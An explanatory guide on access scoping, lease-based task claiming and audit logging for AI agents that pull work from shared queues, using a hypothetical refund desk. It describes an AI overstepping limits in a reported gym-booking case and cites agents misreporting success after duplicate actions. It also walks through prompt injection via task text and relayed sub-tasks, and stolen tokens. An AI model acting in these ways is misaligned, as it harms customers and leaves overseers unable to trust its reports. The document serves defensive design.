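# Audit logging and access scoping for AI agents that take tasks from shared queues

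## How agents take work from a shared queue, and why access limits and logs are needed

An AI agent is a large language model that runs in a loop, using tools and choosing its own actions to complete a task. The tools are ordinary software functions, such as a database query, a web request or a command that refunds a payment. The surrounding program gives the model the task and a description of each tool. To use a tool, the model writes a structured request, known as a tool call. The program carries out the call and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then chooses its next step. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software. A growing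 share of those tools take actions.

The simplest way to use an agent is to open a session, type a request and watch, but this takes a good deal of attention. Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock (2026), in *An open-source spec for Codex orchestration*, report that most engineers on their team at OpenAI could manage three to five sessions of the company's coding agent at once before switching between them became painful. The team therefore let the agents "pull work from our task tracker".

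A task queue is a shared list of work items from which agents take tasks. It can be a project board, a ticket system, or a message queue (software that holds messages until another program collects them). Agents usually get work by polling, in which a program checks the queue for open tasks at a fixed interval. The agent may poll the queue itself, or a supervising program may do so and start an agent for each task it finds. OpenAI's Symphony uses a supervising program, which polls every 30 seconds by default. In an interactive session, the person who wants the work decides when the agent starts and can interrupt it. With polling, an open task is enough to start an agent, regardless of who wrote the task or whether that person is watching.

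### The refund desk

A hypothetical company's refund desk has twenty agents that poll one board for tasks every 30 seconds. Together they handle 500 tasks a day and make about 40 tool calls on each, or about 20,000 actions a day. A reviewer spending ten seconds on each action would need about 56 hours to check one day's work, so nobody reviews every action.

Task T-417 comes from a customer who paid twice and wants the duplicate $60 charge refunded. The task text also includes a request for the customer list.

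As first built, the desk gives each agent its own token, which the company's services accept as proof of identity for one hour. The services do not check leases (time-limited claims on a task), so an agent with a valid token can keep acting on T-417 after the board has reassigned the task.

### What a shared queue changes

Strangers can write the instructions that an agent takes from a shared queue. Even inside OpenAI, the group filing tasks quickly grew more varied. Kotliarskyi and colleagues describe a product manager and a designer who file requests directly, and agents that file new tasks when they notice further work. Other agents then pick up many of those new tasks. At a refund desk, the requests come from customers, most of whom the company knows little about. Their words reach the model through the same channel as the company's own instructions.

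The person who wrote a task is usually absent when an agent works on it. Kotliarskyi and colleagues say that they lost the ability to nudge agents in the middle of a task, and that some results completely failed to do what was wanted. This did little harm to a team writing software, because people reviewed the results and could throw them away. A refund desk can rely less on later review, since a payment has left the company by the time anyone looks at it.

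More than one agent may also work on a task. A supervisor restarts an agent that crashes or stalls, and some agents start sub-agents for parts of the work. The guidance *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes a scenario in which several agents together wrongly approve a payment. Different agents handle planning, retrieval and execution, the logs are fragmented, and investigators struggle to tell which component caused the error.

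The agents are harder to tell apart than employees. The twenty agents at the refund desk run the same model with the same instructions and tools, so an investigator cannot identify one by how it works. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that agents may act differently on prompts that appear identical, so the investigator also cannot rely on rerunning T-417 to reproduce the original behaviour. Unless the system recorded which agent acted at the time, that information may be permanently lost.

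### Credentials, principals and least privilege

A credential is a key or token that a service accepts as proof of identity or permission. Its scope is the set of actions, objects and times that it allows. For example, "issue refunds" is a wide scope, while "return up to $60 on this order before noon" is a narrow one. Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation determines whether that party may do what it is asking to do. A service can authenticate a token and still need to refuse the request because the token's holder should not be allowed to make it.

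The principal is the person, team or organisation on whose authority an agent acts. Saltzer and Schroeder used the word more broadly in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), defining a principal as the entity to which a system grants authorisations, and "thus the unit of accountability in a computer system". An agent can be a principal in that sense, and the Australian Signals Directorate recommends that developers build each agent as a distinct principal with its own keys or certificates. The narrower sense is useful at a refund desk because it distinguishes agent 7, which issued the refund, from the head of customer support, who gave the desk authority to issue refunds, and an agent cannot answer to a customer or a court for how it used that authority.

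Authority was easier to trace in older software, where a logged-in user pressed a button and the program did what the button was for. Surapani and colleagues point out that with agents, four roles may be split among four parties. In T-417, the customer makes the request, the model chooses the action, the program around the model holds the token, and the payment service carries out the call. This separation brings back an old weakness that security researchers call the confused deputy, in which an intermediary uses its own authority to do something the requester has no right to do. For example, an agent that reads a customer's message may be able to open the company's customer list, which no customer can open.

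Least privilege is the usual starting point for limiting such damage. The principle comes from the same 1975 paper, in a passage that Levchenko (2017) reproduced in *Principles* for a university course in computer security. Under it, every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This is mainly meant to limit the harm from an accident or error. It also reduces the number of ways privileged programs can interact, which makes unintended uses of a privilege less likely, and it leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse. For example, if a customer list leaks and only one of twenty agents could have read it that morning, investigators can start with that agent instead of having to examine all twenty.

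The principle is hard to apply to agents on a queue because their tasks vary. A payroll program has one job, so an administrator can work out once what access it needs. An agent at the refund desk may refund a duplicate charge at nine o'clock and correct a delivery address at ten. A fixed set of permissions has to cover every kind of task that might arrive, so it gives the agent more access than it needs for nearly all of them. T-417, for example, requires only permission to view one customer's payments and issue a single $60 refund.

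A second principle in the passage, complete mediation, requires that "every access to every object must be checked for authority". It depends on a reliable way to identify the source of each request, and it calls for caution about saving the result of an earlier check to gain speed. The Australian Signals Directorate gives a hypothetical scenario close to the refund desk, and no step in it requires an exotic technique. An agent sorts support tickets and relies on permissions that the system checked only at start-up. An attacker takes over a scheduling component, uses the stale permissions to reach account functions, and moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds.

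A common place for such checks is a gateway, a component outside the agent that receives its tool calls and can allow, refuse and record them. If the agent has no other route to the services, its calls must go through the gateway even when it misreads its instructions or follows someone else's.

### Audit logs and debugging traces

Access limits don't record what an agent does within them, so an organisation also needs an audit log, a protected record of actions that lets others establish later who did what. The security glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes a definition of an *audit log* as "a record providing documentary evidence of specific events". Its definition of an *audit trail* is more demanding. An audit trail is a chronological record sufficient to reconstruct and examine the sequence of events around an operation, from its start to its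 result.

Most teams that run agents already keep plenty of records. Engineers collect traces, which follow a request step by step through the software, to find faults. The Symphony specification that Kotliarskyi and colleagues published is typical in asking for enough visibility "to operate and debug multiple concurrent agent runs". A trace built for that purpose can lack the information needed to settle a dispute. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) gives the example of a tool history which shows that an agent sent a message. The history may not show which user request authorised the recipient, which company policy permitted the message or whether private data went with it.

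Traces may also be incomplete on purpose, because storing all of them is expensive and engineers often keep only a sample. *Sampling*, part of the documentation for the widely used tracing toolkit OpenTelemetry, explains that in high-volume systems a sample of 1% or less can commonly represent the rest very accurately. This is true and useful for measuring how slow a service is. But at the refund desk, a random 1% sample would record only five tasks a day, with a one in a hundred chance of including T-417.

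*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes logging, which helps people debug, from audit, which produces evidence for adjudication. It therefore requires audit records to share one fixed structure, cover every decision, be tamper-evident (built so that later alteration can be detected) and remain usable when some information is missing. A real system can fall short of these design requirements without anyone noticing. Completeness is the hardest to confirm. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that tools may operate outside what an organisation monitors, and a log with no gaps in its numbering can still be missing actions that never reached it.

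A transcript is another kind of record that stores the text of an agent's run, including its inputs, tool calls and any visible reasoning. For T-417, it would contain the line about the customer list and whatever the model wrote after reading it. It would not contain calls that somebody else made with the agent's token, so it cannot replace a log kept by the services.

Keeping all logs forever is not a solution either. *When Agents Act Unwatched* points out that detailed logs can expose customers' content, credentials and workers' activity to people who do not need to see them. Long runs also produce so much repetitive text that the few relevant lines are hard to find.

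### Four explanations for one entry

Suppose the refund desk's log shows that agent 7's token was used to open the customer list at 10:14, while the agent was working on T-417. There are at least four possible explanations for that entry.

The agent may have needed only one customer's record but misread a tool description and fetched the whole list. In that case, nobody intended harm, and a narrower lookup tool would probably prevent a repeat.

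The agent may instead have followed the line in the task. This is prompt injection, in which an agent treats text in the material it reads as an instruction. Surapani and colleagues describe it as a way around authorisation, because the agent acts on untrusted content with the authority of the human principal. The token was genuine and the right agent used it, but the instruction came from the wrong source, which an ordinary access log has no field to record.

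A third possibility is that someone stole agent 7's token and used it from elsewhere to open the list. The Australian Signals Directorate says that attackers can steal keys when organisations leave them unchanged, share them among agents or protect them poorly. Giving each agent its own one-hour token reduces the risk, but an hour is ample time to copy a list. In another of the agency's scenarios, an intruder uses a trusted agent's identity to change contracts and approve payments, and detection is delayed because the audit logs look legitimate.

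Finally, the agent may have knowingly exceeded its task. Here, "knowingly" means only that the limit was in the agent's input, and that its reasoning or behaviour indicates it took the limit into account and went past it. This is hard to establish, as a case from August 2026 shows. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) discussed a news report about an AI assistant that changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo it. The user had not explicitly approved the removal, although it served their request. The agency treats this as an example of goal misalignment, where an agent reaches its objective in a way nobody intended. We cannot tell from the outcome alone whether the assistant had registered the booking rule as a limit or simply found a method that worked.

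Each cause needs a different remedy, and the wrong one can leave the fault in place. Cancelling agent 7's token would stop someone who had stolen it, but it would not remove a planted instruction, because the next agent to take T-417 would read the same line. Rewriting the task text would not help if the model disregards limits in pursuit of its goal. In that case, the company might have to withdraw all twenty agents, because they share the model.

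To choose between the four accounts, an investigator has to establish which agent held T-417 at 10:14 and whether another had held it before. Establishing on whose authority that agent was acting requires a delegation chain, the recorded line of authority from the principal through any agents to the service. The investigator also needs to know what the credential and the company's policy allowed for this task at that moment, which calls the services carried out, and with what result. Finally, the investigator has to determine whether the record itself is reliable. In one scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, an agent with broad write access installs a security patch and, at a malicious insider's request, also deletes the firewall logs. If agent 7 could delete log entries at the refund desk, the investigator might not be able to rely on the entry for 10:14 or on the absence of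 other entries.

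## Assigning each task to one agent at a time

An investigator can tell which agent held T-417 at a given moment only if the queue assigns each task to one agent at a time and records each assignment. This is difficult because agents crash and stall. A queue that never reoffered tasks would lose any task whose first agent crashed before finishing it, so most queues sometimes offer a task twice.

### The life of a task

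A task starts when a person or a program writes it to the board. At the refund desk, a web form does this when a customer submits a complaint. The task becomes eligible for an agent to take once it meets the board's conditions. Typically, it must be marked open, not held by another agent, and not blocked by an unfinished task.

An agent takes an eligible task by claiming it. The claim has to be atomic, meaning that the system checks whether the task is free and assigns it in a single step. Twenty agents that each poll every 30 seconds together read the board once every 1.5 seconds on average, so two will sometimes read it at almost the same moment. If both see that T-417 is open and then write their names on it, both may start work on the refund. A database can prevent this with a conditional update ("make agent A the holder if there is no holder"), which succeeds for one agent and fails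 for the other. Anthropic used the version-control system git for the same purpose in an experiment with parallel coding agents. Each agent claimed a task by writing a text file to a shared folder, and if two tried to claim the same one, git forced the second to pick another.

If an agent with a permanent claim on a task crashed, no other agent could take the task. Most systems therefore use a lease, which expires after a set time unless the agent renews it with a periodic signal, or heartbeat. If the program around the model renews the lease on a timer, a model stuck in a loop can hold the task for as long as the program runs. But if only a finished tool call renews the lease, it may expire while the model is working through a long step.

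The claim ends when the agent completes the task, fails or hands it to a person. After a failure, the task usually goes back to the queue, often after a delay that grows with each failure. After a hand-off, the person may take days to answer. Agent2Agent, a protocol through which one agent asks another to do work, has a task status for this wait. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from a project that builds identity software for agents, explains that a paused agent can pass its request for authorisation up a chain of agents until it reaches someone who can decide. The protocol does not define what the resulting permission covers or how long it lasts. The refund desk's board should therefore record what the manager approved ("one refund of $60 on this order"), since a bare approval of T-417 could later be mistaken for permission to do anything the task mentions.

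### Why a task can arrive twice

Amazon's Simple Queue Service (SQS) is a message queue that companies rent from the cloud provider AWS. According to AWS's *Amazon SQS visibility timeout*, a message stays in the queue after a worker receives it but becomes invisible to other workers for a set time, 30 seconds by default. This timeout is in effect a lease on the message. The worker must delete the message when it has finished. If it doesn't do so before the timeout ends, the message becomes visible again and any worker can take it.

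An agent that makes 40 tool calls on a task will often need more than 30 seconds, so the default 30-second timeout would return many tasks to the queue while the first agent was still working on them. If the processing time is uncertain, AWS recommends starting with a short timeout, such as two minutes, and using a heartbeat to extend it. The total can't exceed 12 hours from when the message is first received. A refund that waits all weekend for a manager would exceed that limit, so the desk should end the agent's claim at the hand-off and give the task a status such as "waiting for approval". AWS suggests a dead-letter queue for messages that fail repeatedly, which keeps them out of the main queue until someone has examined them.

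Engineers call this behaviour at-least-once delivery. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) contrasts it with exactly-once execution, in which each operation takes effect a single time despite failures. A queue cannot guarantee exactly-once execution by itself, because a worker that has stopped responding may have crashed before or just after issuing the refund, or may just be slow. The queue therefore risks a second payment if it offers the task again and no payment if it doesn't.

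A queue may deliver a message again even if the worker deletes it promptly. AWS's *Amazon SQS at-least-once delivery* explains that the service stores copies of each message on several servers. If one of those servers is unavailable when the worker deletes the message, its copy remains and may be delivered again. AWS tells developers to make their applications idempotent, so that processing the same message twice does no harm. Developers have to design this into actions such as sending a refund, which could otherwise pay the customer twice.

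### How T-417 can pay twice

Suppose the refund desk uses ten-minute leases and its refund tool returns a given amount against an order. The customer in T-417 paid $60 twice on one order, so the payment service would accept two refunds of $60. Each time an agent claims a task, the board gives the claim a fencing number one higher than the last.

| Time | Event | Fencing number |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00:00 | Agent A claims T-417, then stalls before its first renewal | 1 |
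| 09:10:00 | A's lease lapses and T-417 becomes eligible again | |
| 09:10:20 | Agent B polls the board and claims T-417 | 2 |
| 09:12:00 | B refunds $60 | 2 |
| 09:13:00 | A resumes where it stopped and refunds $60 | 1 |

Each agent followed its instructions, and the board never showed two holders at once, but the company lost $60. A's token was valid for an hour, so the refund service still accepted it at 09:13.

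Even if A checks its lease just before paying, the payment can still go through after the lease has lapsed. Kleppmann (2016) explains in *How to do distributed locking* that a program can pause at any point, including between the check and the payment. The request may also be slow to arrive. Kleppmann cites an incident at GitHub in which the network delayed packets for about 90 seconds, long enough for a request sent under a valid lease to arrive after the lease has lapsed.

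Kleppmann's remedy is to send the fencing number with every write. At 09:12, the refund service stores 2 as the highest number it has received for T-417. When A's request arrives a minute later with the number 1, the service refuses it. The service has to store a number for each task, compare and update it in the same step as the payment, and reject any request that lacks one. The board or gateway should attach the number, because a model that writes it into a tool call can get it wrong.

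The fencing number would not have helped if A had resumed at 09:11. The refund service would have received no number higher than 1, so it would have paid A's refund, then paid B's, numbered 2, a minute later. To prevent this, the board can send the new number to the service as soon as B claims the task, or the service can check the current number with the board before every payment. Neither method helps if A issues the refund at 09:09, while its lease is valid, and crashes before reporting it, because B then has a current claim and no record of the first refund.

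That case calls for an idempotency key, a label that stays the same each time a program sends the same intended payment. The program around the agents could build it from the task number and the charge, so that A and B send identical keys. The refund service saves the key and the result together with the payment. When the key arrives again, the service returns the saved result without paying again. It should reject a known key that arrives with a different amount, and it must keep each key for longer than the longest possible delay before a retry. If the service discarded keys after a day, a task that failed on Friday and resumed on Monday could trigger a second payment.

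A payment system needs both the key and the fencing number. The key prevents the second payment but does not stop A from continuing. At 09:13, the service would return B's successful result to A, which could then email the customer or change the order. The fencing number blocks those later actions if the services that perform them also check it.

### What experiments found about retries

A capable agent can avoid some duplicates by checking whether an action has already happened before repeating it. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) ran nine recent models through 25,930 simulated episodes, most of which included a fault such as a lost reply, and compared each outcome with a hidden ledger of what had happened. When the action had succeeded and only the reply was missing, the frontier models almost always checked first, and they repeated the action in 0.5% of episodes. They repeated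 it in 56% of episodes when the original request was still on its way, and the figure was 74% when the network delivered one request twice.

Li proves that better models cannot solve the problem of the delayed request by checking alone. Until a delayed request arrives, every check returns the same answer as it would if the request had been lost. An agent that always finishes the job must resend a lost request, so it will also resend a delayed one and cause a duplicate. Waiting helps only if the longest possible delay is known. In a test with delays of up to two hours, waiting an hour before checking resulted in exactly one action in 84% of episodes, and episodes took 50 minutes on average. When software automatically attached a key to every write, the figure was 94% and the average time was a minute and a half.

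Offering keys on every write cut the overall duplicate rate from 28% to 4%, even when the agents had to attach the keys themselves. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left the key off the first request or changed it for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1" to the end. This is a good reason to let the surrounding program create the key, especially at the refund desk, where two agents that each invented a key would have no reason to choose the same one. Li also found that agents reported success in 90% of the episodes in which they had duplicated an action, so a "done" from both A and B is weak evidence of how many payments left the company.

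Marla and Bhatnagar (2026), in *Permission to Retry*, tested the recovery rules using a synthetic refund and scripted decisions in place of a model. Each rule faced the same 42 sequences of events. Resending the refund with its original key passed 31. It paid more than once in nine sequences, where the payment service did not support keys or had stopped honouring them, and it sometimes sent a refund again after the permission to pay had gone. Rechecking the permission but resending with a new key passed 36, and the other six ended in double payments. The only rule that passed all 42 looked up the earlier request and never sent another, though it left six outcomes unknown.

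These tests are small and artificial, but they suggest that an attempt needs more statuses than "completed" and "failed". A refund desk also needs "outcome unknown", which should send the task to a person who can ask the payment provider what happened. If the task went straight back in the queue, the next agent might guess whether the refund had gone through.

### How OpenAI's Symphony assigns tasks

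The Symphony specification that Kotliarskyi and colleagues published in April 2026 makes simpler choices, which suit a team that can throw away bad code. Every 30 seconds, the supervising program checks on the running agents, then fetches tickets with an active status ("Todo" or "In Progress" by default). It sorts these by priority and age and starts agents until it reaches a limit, normally ten at once. It skips tickets it has already claimed and "Todo" tickets that are waiting on unfinished work.

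The polling interval also limits how quickly a person can stop an agent. If someone cancels a ticket, the supervisor stops the worker at the next poll. If the supervisor cannot reach the board, it leaves the workers running and tries again later. Because of this delay, the cancellation time doesn't show when the agent stopped acting on the task. A delay of half a minute is harmless for a code change but long enough for an agent to issue a refund.

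Each ticket has its own workspace, a folder in which the agent runs. This makes it easy to trace a stray file to its ticket. But later attempts reuse the folder, so a file's location does not show which attempt wrote it.

The supervisor makes every assignment and keeps its claims in memory, which prevents two of its own workers from taking the same ticket. If an agent produces no events for five minutes, the supervisor stops the worker and schedules a retry. However, two supervisors polling the same board would not have access to each other's claims. A restart also erases the claims, because the specification deliberately avoids a persistent database. The supervisor then rebuilds its state from the board and the folders on disk, so a ticket marked "In Progress" is eligible again even if an agent process from before the restart is still running. An investigator has to work out from the logs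 which agent held the ticket an hour earlier.

Symphony numbers its attempts, but those numbers could not serve as fencing numbers, because the first run has none and two later runs on the same ticket can share one. The first retry after a failure is attempt 1, and so is the follow-up run that the supervisor schedules whenever a worker exits normally.

The agent usually adds comments to the ticket and changes its status itself, often to a hand-off state such as "Human Review". It uses a tool that relies on the supervisor's access to the board. This sensibly keeps the access token from the agent, but every agent's updates then appear under one account, so the ticket's history doesn't show which agent made them. The agent whose conduct may be in question also writes the record of what happened.

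### Designs with durable claims

logicalicy's *Symphony*, a modified version that its developer describes as a production implementation, moves more of this information out of memory. It places a lock on the project board itself, where other supervisors can see it. It also adds a numbered label to each ticket and uses the number to control updates. In this general technique, known as optimistic concurrency, a program notes the current number and its update succeeds only if the number has not changed in the meantime. A worker that has slept through a reassignment would find a newer number and fail. The supervisor also writes its own comments and status changes, so the ticket's history no longer depends on the agent alone, and each attempt has a separate log file.

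These numbers protect only the board. If agent A refunded a customer while holding an old number, the ticket would still be correct, but the refund would go through because the payment service was never sent the number.

The claim files in Anthropic's git experiment keep a durable record with less effort. Course slides from UT Austin show a simplified version in which the agent writes its name into the file and commits it. Git keeps old versions, so the history shows who claimed a task and when, even after the file is deleted. This record relies on agents giving their own names truthfully, so it is acceptable among cooperating agents but weak evidence in a dispute.

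### Who may create and edit tasks

Even a correct claim on T-417 shows only who did the work, not who asked for it. In Symphony, the supervisor's record of each ticket includes a title, description, labels and dates, but has no field for the author. The supervisor therefore lacks the information to enforce a rule such as "only start work that a manager has filed." When a task is created, the refund desk should record the author from the customer's login or the employee's account, because anyone can type a name into the task's text.

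The desk could also require a person to approve each task before it becomes eligible. At 30 seconds each, approving the day's 500 tasks would take a little over four hours, compared with about 56 hours to review every action. Anyone who read T-417 would probably notice the request for the customer list. They would be less likely to notice such a request in an attachment that only the agent opened, so approval reduces the risk of prompt injection but doesn't remove it.

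Approval has little value if someone can change the task afterwards. Symphony sends the full ticket text to the agent at the start of a run, and later turns contain only guidance to continue. If a manager edits the description halfway through, the board shows the new wording while the agent may still be working from the old. A retry starts from the edited text, so two attempts at one ticket can have different instructions. Such edits are part of normal use. In frantic.im's *Building Symphony*, Symphony's builder describes rewriting a ticket's description when an agent has gone badly wrong, then moving the ticket to "Rework" status so that the agent starts again. The refund desk can still allow these edits if it stores the text each attempt received and cancels the earlier approval whenever someone edits the ticket.

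Accounts differ on whether anyone approves the tickets that Symphony's agents file. InfoQ's *OpenAI Open-Sources Symphony, a SPEC.md for Autonomous Coding Agent Orchestration* (2026) reports that a human developer reviews these tickets before Symphony assigns them. Kotliarskyi and colleagues more loosely describe tickets that the team "can evaluate and schedule later". The specification has no approval step, and a ticket with an active status and no blockers is eligible whoever wrote it. In a stress test, Symphony's builder created a ticket that told an agent to keep filing feature requests in an endless loop. Other agents picked up the requests, broke each other's work and got stuck on conflicts, which frantic.im calls "total chaos". The test used a toy project without the usual engineering safeguards, but nothing in the assignment process stopped the loop.

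On a refund desk, the greater danger is that a request looks more trustworthy each time an agent passes it on. Suppose agent A reads the line about the customer list but cannot open the list. It files a new task, T-418, which reads "Export customer list to check for duplicate charges". The new task comes from an internal account and does not mention the customer's message. Agent B, which has wider access, claims the task and exports the list. The delegation chain runs from the head of customer support through A, T-418 and B to the customer database, and only T-417 records the stranger whose message led to the export.

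To keep that link, each task that an agent creates should carry the number of the task and attempt that produced it. It should start out unapproved and give no more authority than its parent did. Software can enforce these rules when the task is created. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, which documents a feature that lets several coding agents share a task list, describes a hook, a small program that runs whenever an agent creates a task and can block it. The refund desk could use one to reject tasks that name no parent, or to stop an agent from creating more than a few a day.

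### Signs that assignment has failed

Two active attempts at one task are the easiest fault to detect, since their start and end times overlap. In the double refund, B's attempt begins at 09:10:20, before A's has ended. Some overlap is normal when leases lapse, and people would soon ignore an alarm that went off every time. An action that arrives with an old fencing number deserves more attention, because the earlier worker is still trying to change something.

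A claim may also have no matching end because the agent crashed, a restart wiped the supervisor's list, or the agent finished without updating the board. Anthropic lists this last problem among the known limitations of its agent teams and advises users to check whether the work is done before they correct the status. At the refund desk, that means checking the payment service's records before anyone reopens the task.

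Work done without a claim is the hardest to find because the board has no entry for it. Examples include a refund that names no task and a call from an agent that held no claim at the time. The cause may be a process left over from before a restart, an engineer testing with an agent's token, or someone using a stolen token. Finding such work requires comparing the services' records with the board's list of claims. A refund service that requires a task number and a current fencing number will refuse most of these requests and log each refusal, so that an investigator can follow up.

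## Giving each agent its own identity and a limited credential

The board may record that agent A holds T-417, but the refund service doesn't check the board. It receives a request with a credential attached, and its log can identify the caller only as precisely as that credential does. The credentials a company chooses for its agents therefore determine how much an investigator will be able to learn later.

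### Four ways to identify an agent

In the simplest arrangement, all twenty agents share one key. A company can instead create a service account (a login for software) for each kind of agent, such as refund agents and delivery agents. It can also give every running agent its own identity, or issue tokens that name both the agent and the principal it acts for. The table shows how the entry from 10:14, when agent 7 was working on T-417 and something opened the customer list, would look under each arrangement.

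| Arrangement | What the credential permits | What the 10:14 entry can establish |
|---|---|---|
| One shared key | Everything that any of the twenty agents may do | Someone who had the key opened the list |
| One account per kind of agent | Everything that kind of agent may do | Someone using the refund agents' account opened it |
| One identity per running agent | Everything agent 7 may do, on any task | Someone using agent 7's credential opened it |
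| A token naming principal and agent | What the principal lent to agent 7 for this use | Someone using agent 7's credential opened it on the authority of the head of customer support |

A token that names both agent 7 and the head of customer support could still allow every action at the desk, so it needs further fields that limit the task, the service and the time. None of the four arrangements shows why the list was opened. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, observe that the identity of a running process "authenticates the container and not the content". If agent 7 followed the planted line in T-417, it presented the same credential it would have presented for legitimate work.

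Separate identities also let the company stop one suspected agent while the others keep working. If all twenty agents share a key and investigators suspect agent 7, the company must either leave the key working or stop all twenty.

OpenAI designed many of its research workloads to share one credential for an internal package repository (a store of software components), according to its August 2026 report on a security incident. The company removed that credential from new workloads on 5 and 6 July. A shared credential does not identify which workload made a request, and cancelling it cuts off every workload that uses it.

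Survey evidence suggests that agents often share keys. Otsuka and colleagues cite figures that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared keys and only 21.9% treat agents as independent identities. These figures depend on what respondents know about their own systems. *IETF AIMS*, a developer's blog post from IAMDevBox, cites an analysis of software instead. Of more than 5,200 open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol, 53% relied on static keys and 8.5% used OAuth, the main standard for limited access tokens. That count is second-hand, and published code may differ from what companies run. Both results suggest that weak credential practices are common, but neither shows how many companies could trace an action to one agent.

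NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, explains that a long-lived key is often the fastest way to get an agent working. But anyone who obtains the key can use it, and people often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. The post also warns against lending an agent an employee's login, because the logs would then attribute the agent's actions to the employee.

### Whose authority applies when no user is present

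*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a service should be able to verify that a caller is an AI agent, that it acts for a specific person, and that it has permission for the action. The proposed credential therefore describes the agent, the user and the limits of the delegation, with signatures that the service can check. The paper argues that limits written only into a prompt are one-sided, because the service is not told about them.

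The proposal assumes that a user sends the agent. On the refund desk, that user could plausibly be the customer who wrote T-417, a manager who approved it, or the head of customer support, who owns the queue.

The customer can ask for a refund but can't issue one. If writing a task were enough to confer authority, anyone who filled in the web form would gain the desk's powers. A manager can authorise a particular refund, but many tasks have no approver, and approving one payment doesn't authorise an agent to read the other records it needs. The head of customer support has the power to issue refunds and lent it to the desk.

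The desk should therefore treat the queue's owner as the principal for every task. It should record the customer as the source of the request and limit the agent's access on that basis, since an agent handling a complaint rarely needs records the customer could not see. A manager's approval can extend what the agent may do, but only for the approved action, and the credential should refer to that approval.

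This choice goes against one option in the current standards work. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) allows an agent to act for a user, for a system or on its own behalf. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) requires every agent to work under a user's delegation. An agent can reasonably poll the board in its own name, because polling has little consequence. For refunds, the stricter rule is better, because nobody is accountable for a payment an agent makes on its own behalf.

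The token should name the position of head of customer support instead of the current holder's personal login. The company then needs to record who held the position and when, or an investigator two years later may look up the wrong person.

### From a claim to a service call

OAuth lets a person or company give software limited access to a service without handing over a password. An authorisation server issues a token, which the service accepts within the token's limits. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, is an extension that lets a program trade tokens it already has for a new one suited to a particular use. It defines the request and the fields that record a delegation.

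The process starts when agent A claims T-417 at 09:00:00, with the same ten-minute lease and fencing number 1 as before.

The program around the model must next prove which agent it is running. Kasselman and colleagues recommend that each agent have exactly one identifier and a short-lived credential cryptographically tied to that identifier. SPIFFE, a widely used standard for identifying running software, can provide both. A trusted component checks facts about the process, such as where it is running and what launched it, then issues the credential, so nobody has to copy a permanent secret into the agent's settings.

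The program then sends two tokens to the authorisation server. The subject token represents the party the agent will act for, here the head of customer support. The actor token represents agent A. The request also names the service A would call and the permissions it would have there.

RFC 8693 makes the actor token optional. If a request includes only a subject token, the server can issue a token for impersonation, which makes A indistinguishable from the head of customer support. If the request includes both tokens, the server can issue one for delegation, so that A keeps its own identity and the log can record both parties. The RFC leaves the choice to the server, so the desk has to configure the server to require both tokens.

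The server checks both tokens and whether A may act for this principal. The subject token can name the permitted actor in a `may_act` field. The desk should also have the server check the board to confirm that A still holds T-417 under fencing number 1, a step the standard doesn't include. The server then applies the desk's rules for what such a task allows, which the next section covers, and issues a token that expires no later than the lease.

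Finally, the program attaches the token to A's refund request. The refund service verifies the token, checks the request against the token's limits, pays the refund, and logs the outcome with the token's identifier. Kasselman and colleagues advise services to log an identifier or a hash (a short fingerprint computed from the token) instead of the token, because anyone who read the token in the log could reuse it. They also require that the language model never have access to credentials, because a prompt injection could cause it to reveal them.

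### A token for T-417

Agent A's token might contain the following fields. A real token gives times as a count of seconds; the table uses clock times.

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` | auth.company.example | The server that issued and signed the token |
| `sub` | head-of-support | The subject, whose authority A is using |
| `act` | refund-agent-a | The actor, which is the agent making the request |
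| `aud` | refund-service | The audience, the only service that should accept the token |
| `scope` | refund:create | The kind of action allowed |
| `order` | 88213 | The one order A may refund |
| `max_amount` | $60 | The most A may return |
| `task` | T-417 | The task that justified the token |
| `fence` | 1 | The fencing number of A's claim |
| `iat` | 09:00:05 | The time of issue |
| `exp` | 09:10:00 | The time after which services must refuse the token |
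| `jti` | 7f3c21 | A unique identifier for use in logs |
| `cnf` | fingerprint of A's public key | The key A must prove it holds |

The desk invented the `order`, `max_amount`, `task` and `fence` fields. A service not programmed to enforce them will probably ignore them, and would then accept this token for a $500 refund on another order. NIST points to an OAuth extension, Rich Authorization Requests, as a standard way to express such details.

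The audience field needs care because, as Jones and colleagues explain, a request for several permissions at several services asks for every permission at every service. If A requests "read" and "refund" at both the refund service and the customer database, it is asking for four rights, including the right to read the customer database. Requesting a separate token for each service avoids this. The refund token above then won't work at the database, even if T-417 leads the model to try it there.

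The last field protects against theft. An ordinary token is a bearer token, which works for whoever presents it. Under the DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession) standard, the program around the agent creates a pair of keys and gives the public key to the server, which writes that key's fingerprint into the token. The program then signs each request with the private key, and the service checks the signature against the fingerprint. A thief who copies the token from a log or memory cannot use it without the private key.

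If the customer database had required and recorded a valid signature for the 10:14 entry, an investigator could rule out a thief who had copied only the token. A thief who had taken both the token and the key, or who controlled the program that held them, would still be possible.

### How long a credential should last

A 90-day key that leaks on its first day remains usable for up to 90 days, while a ten-minute token is usable for at most ten minutes. Even so, a thief who sent one $60 refund a second could take $36,000 before the token expired. Limiting the token to one $60 refund on one order would reduce that loss more than the short expiry does, provided the refund service also tracks what it has already paid.

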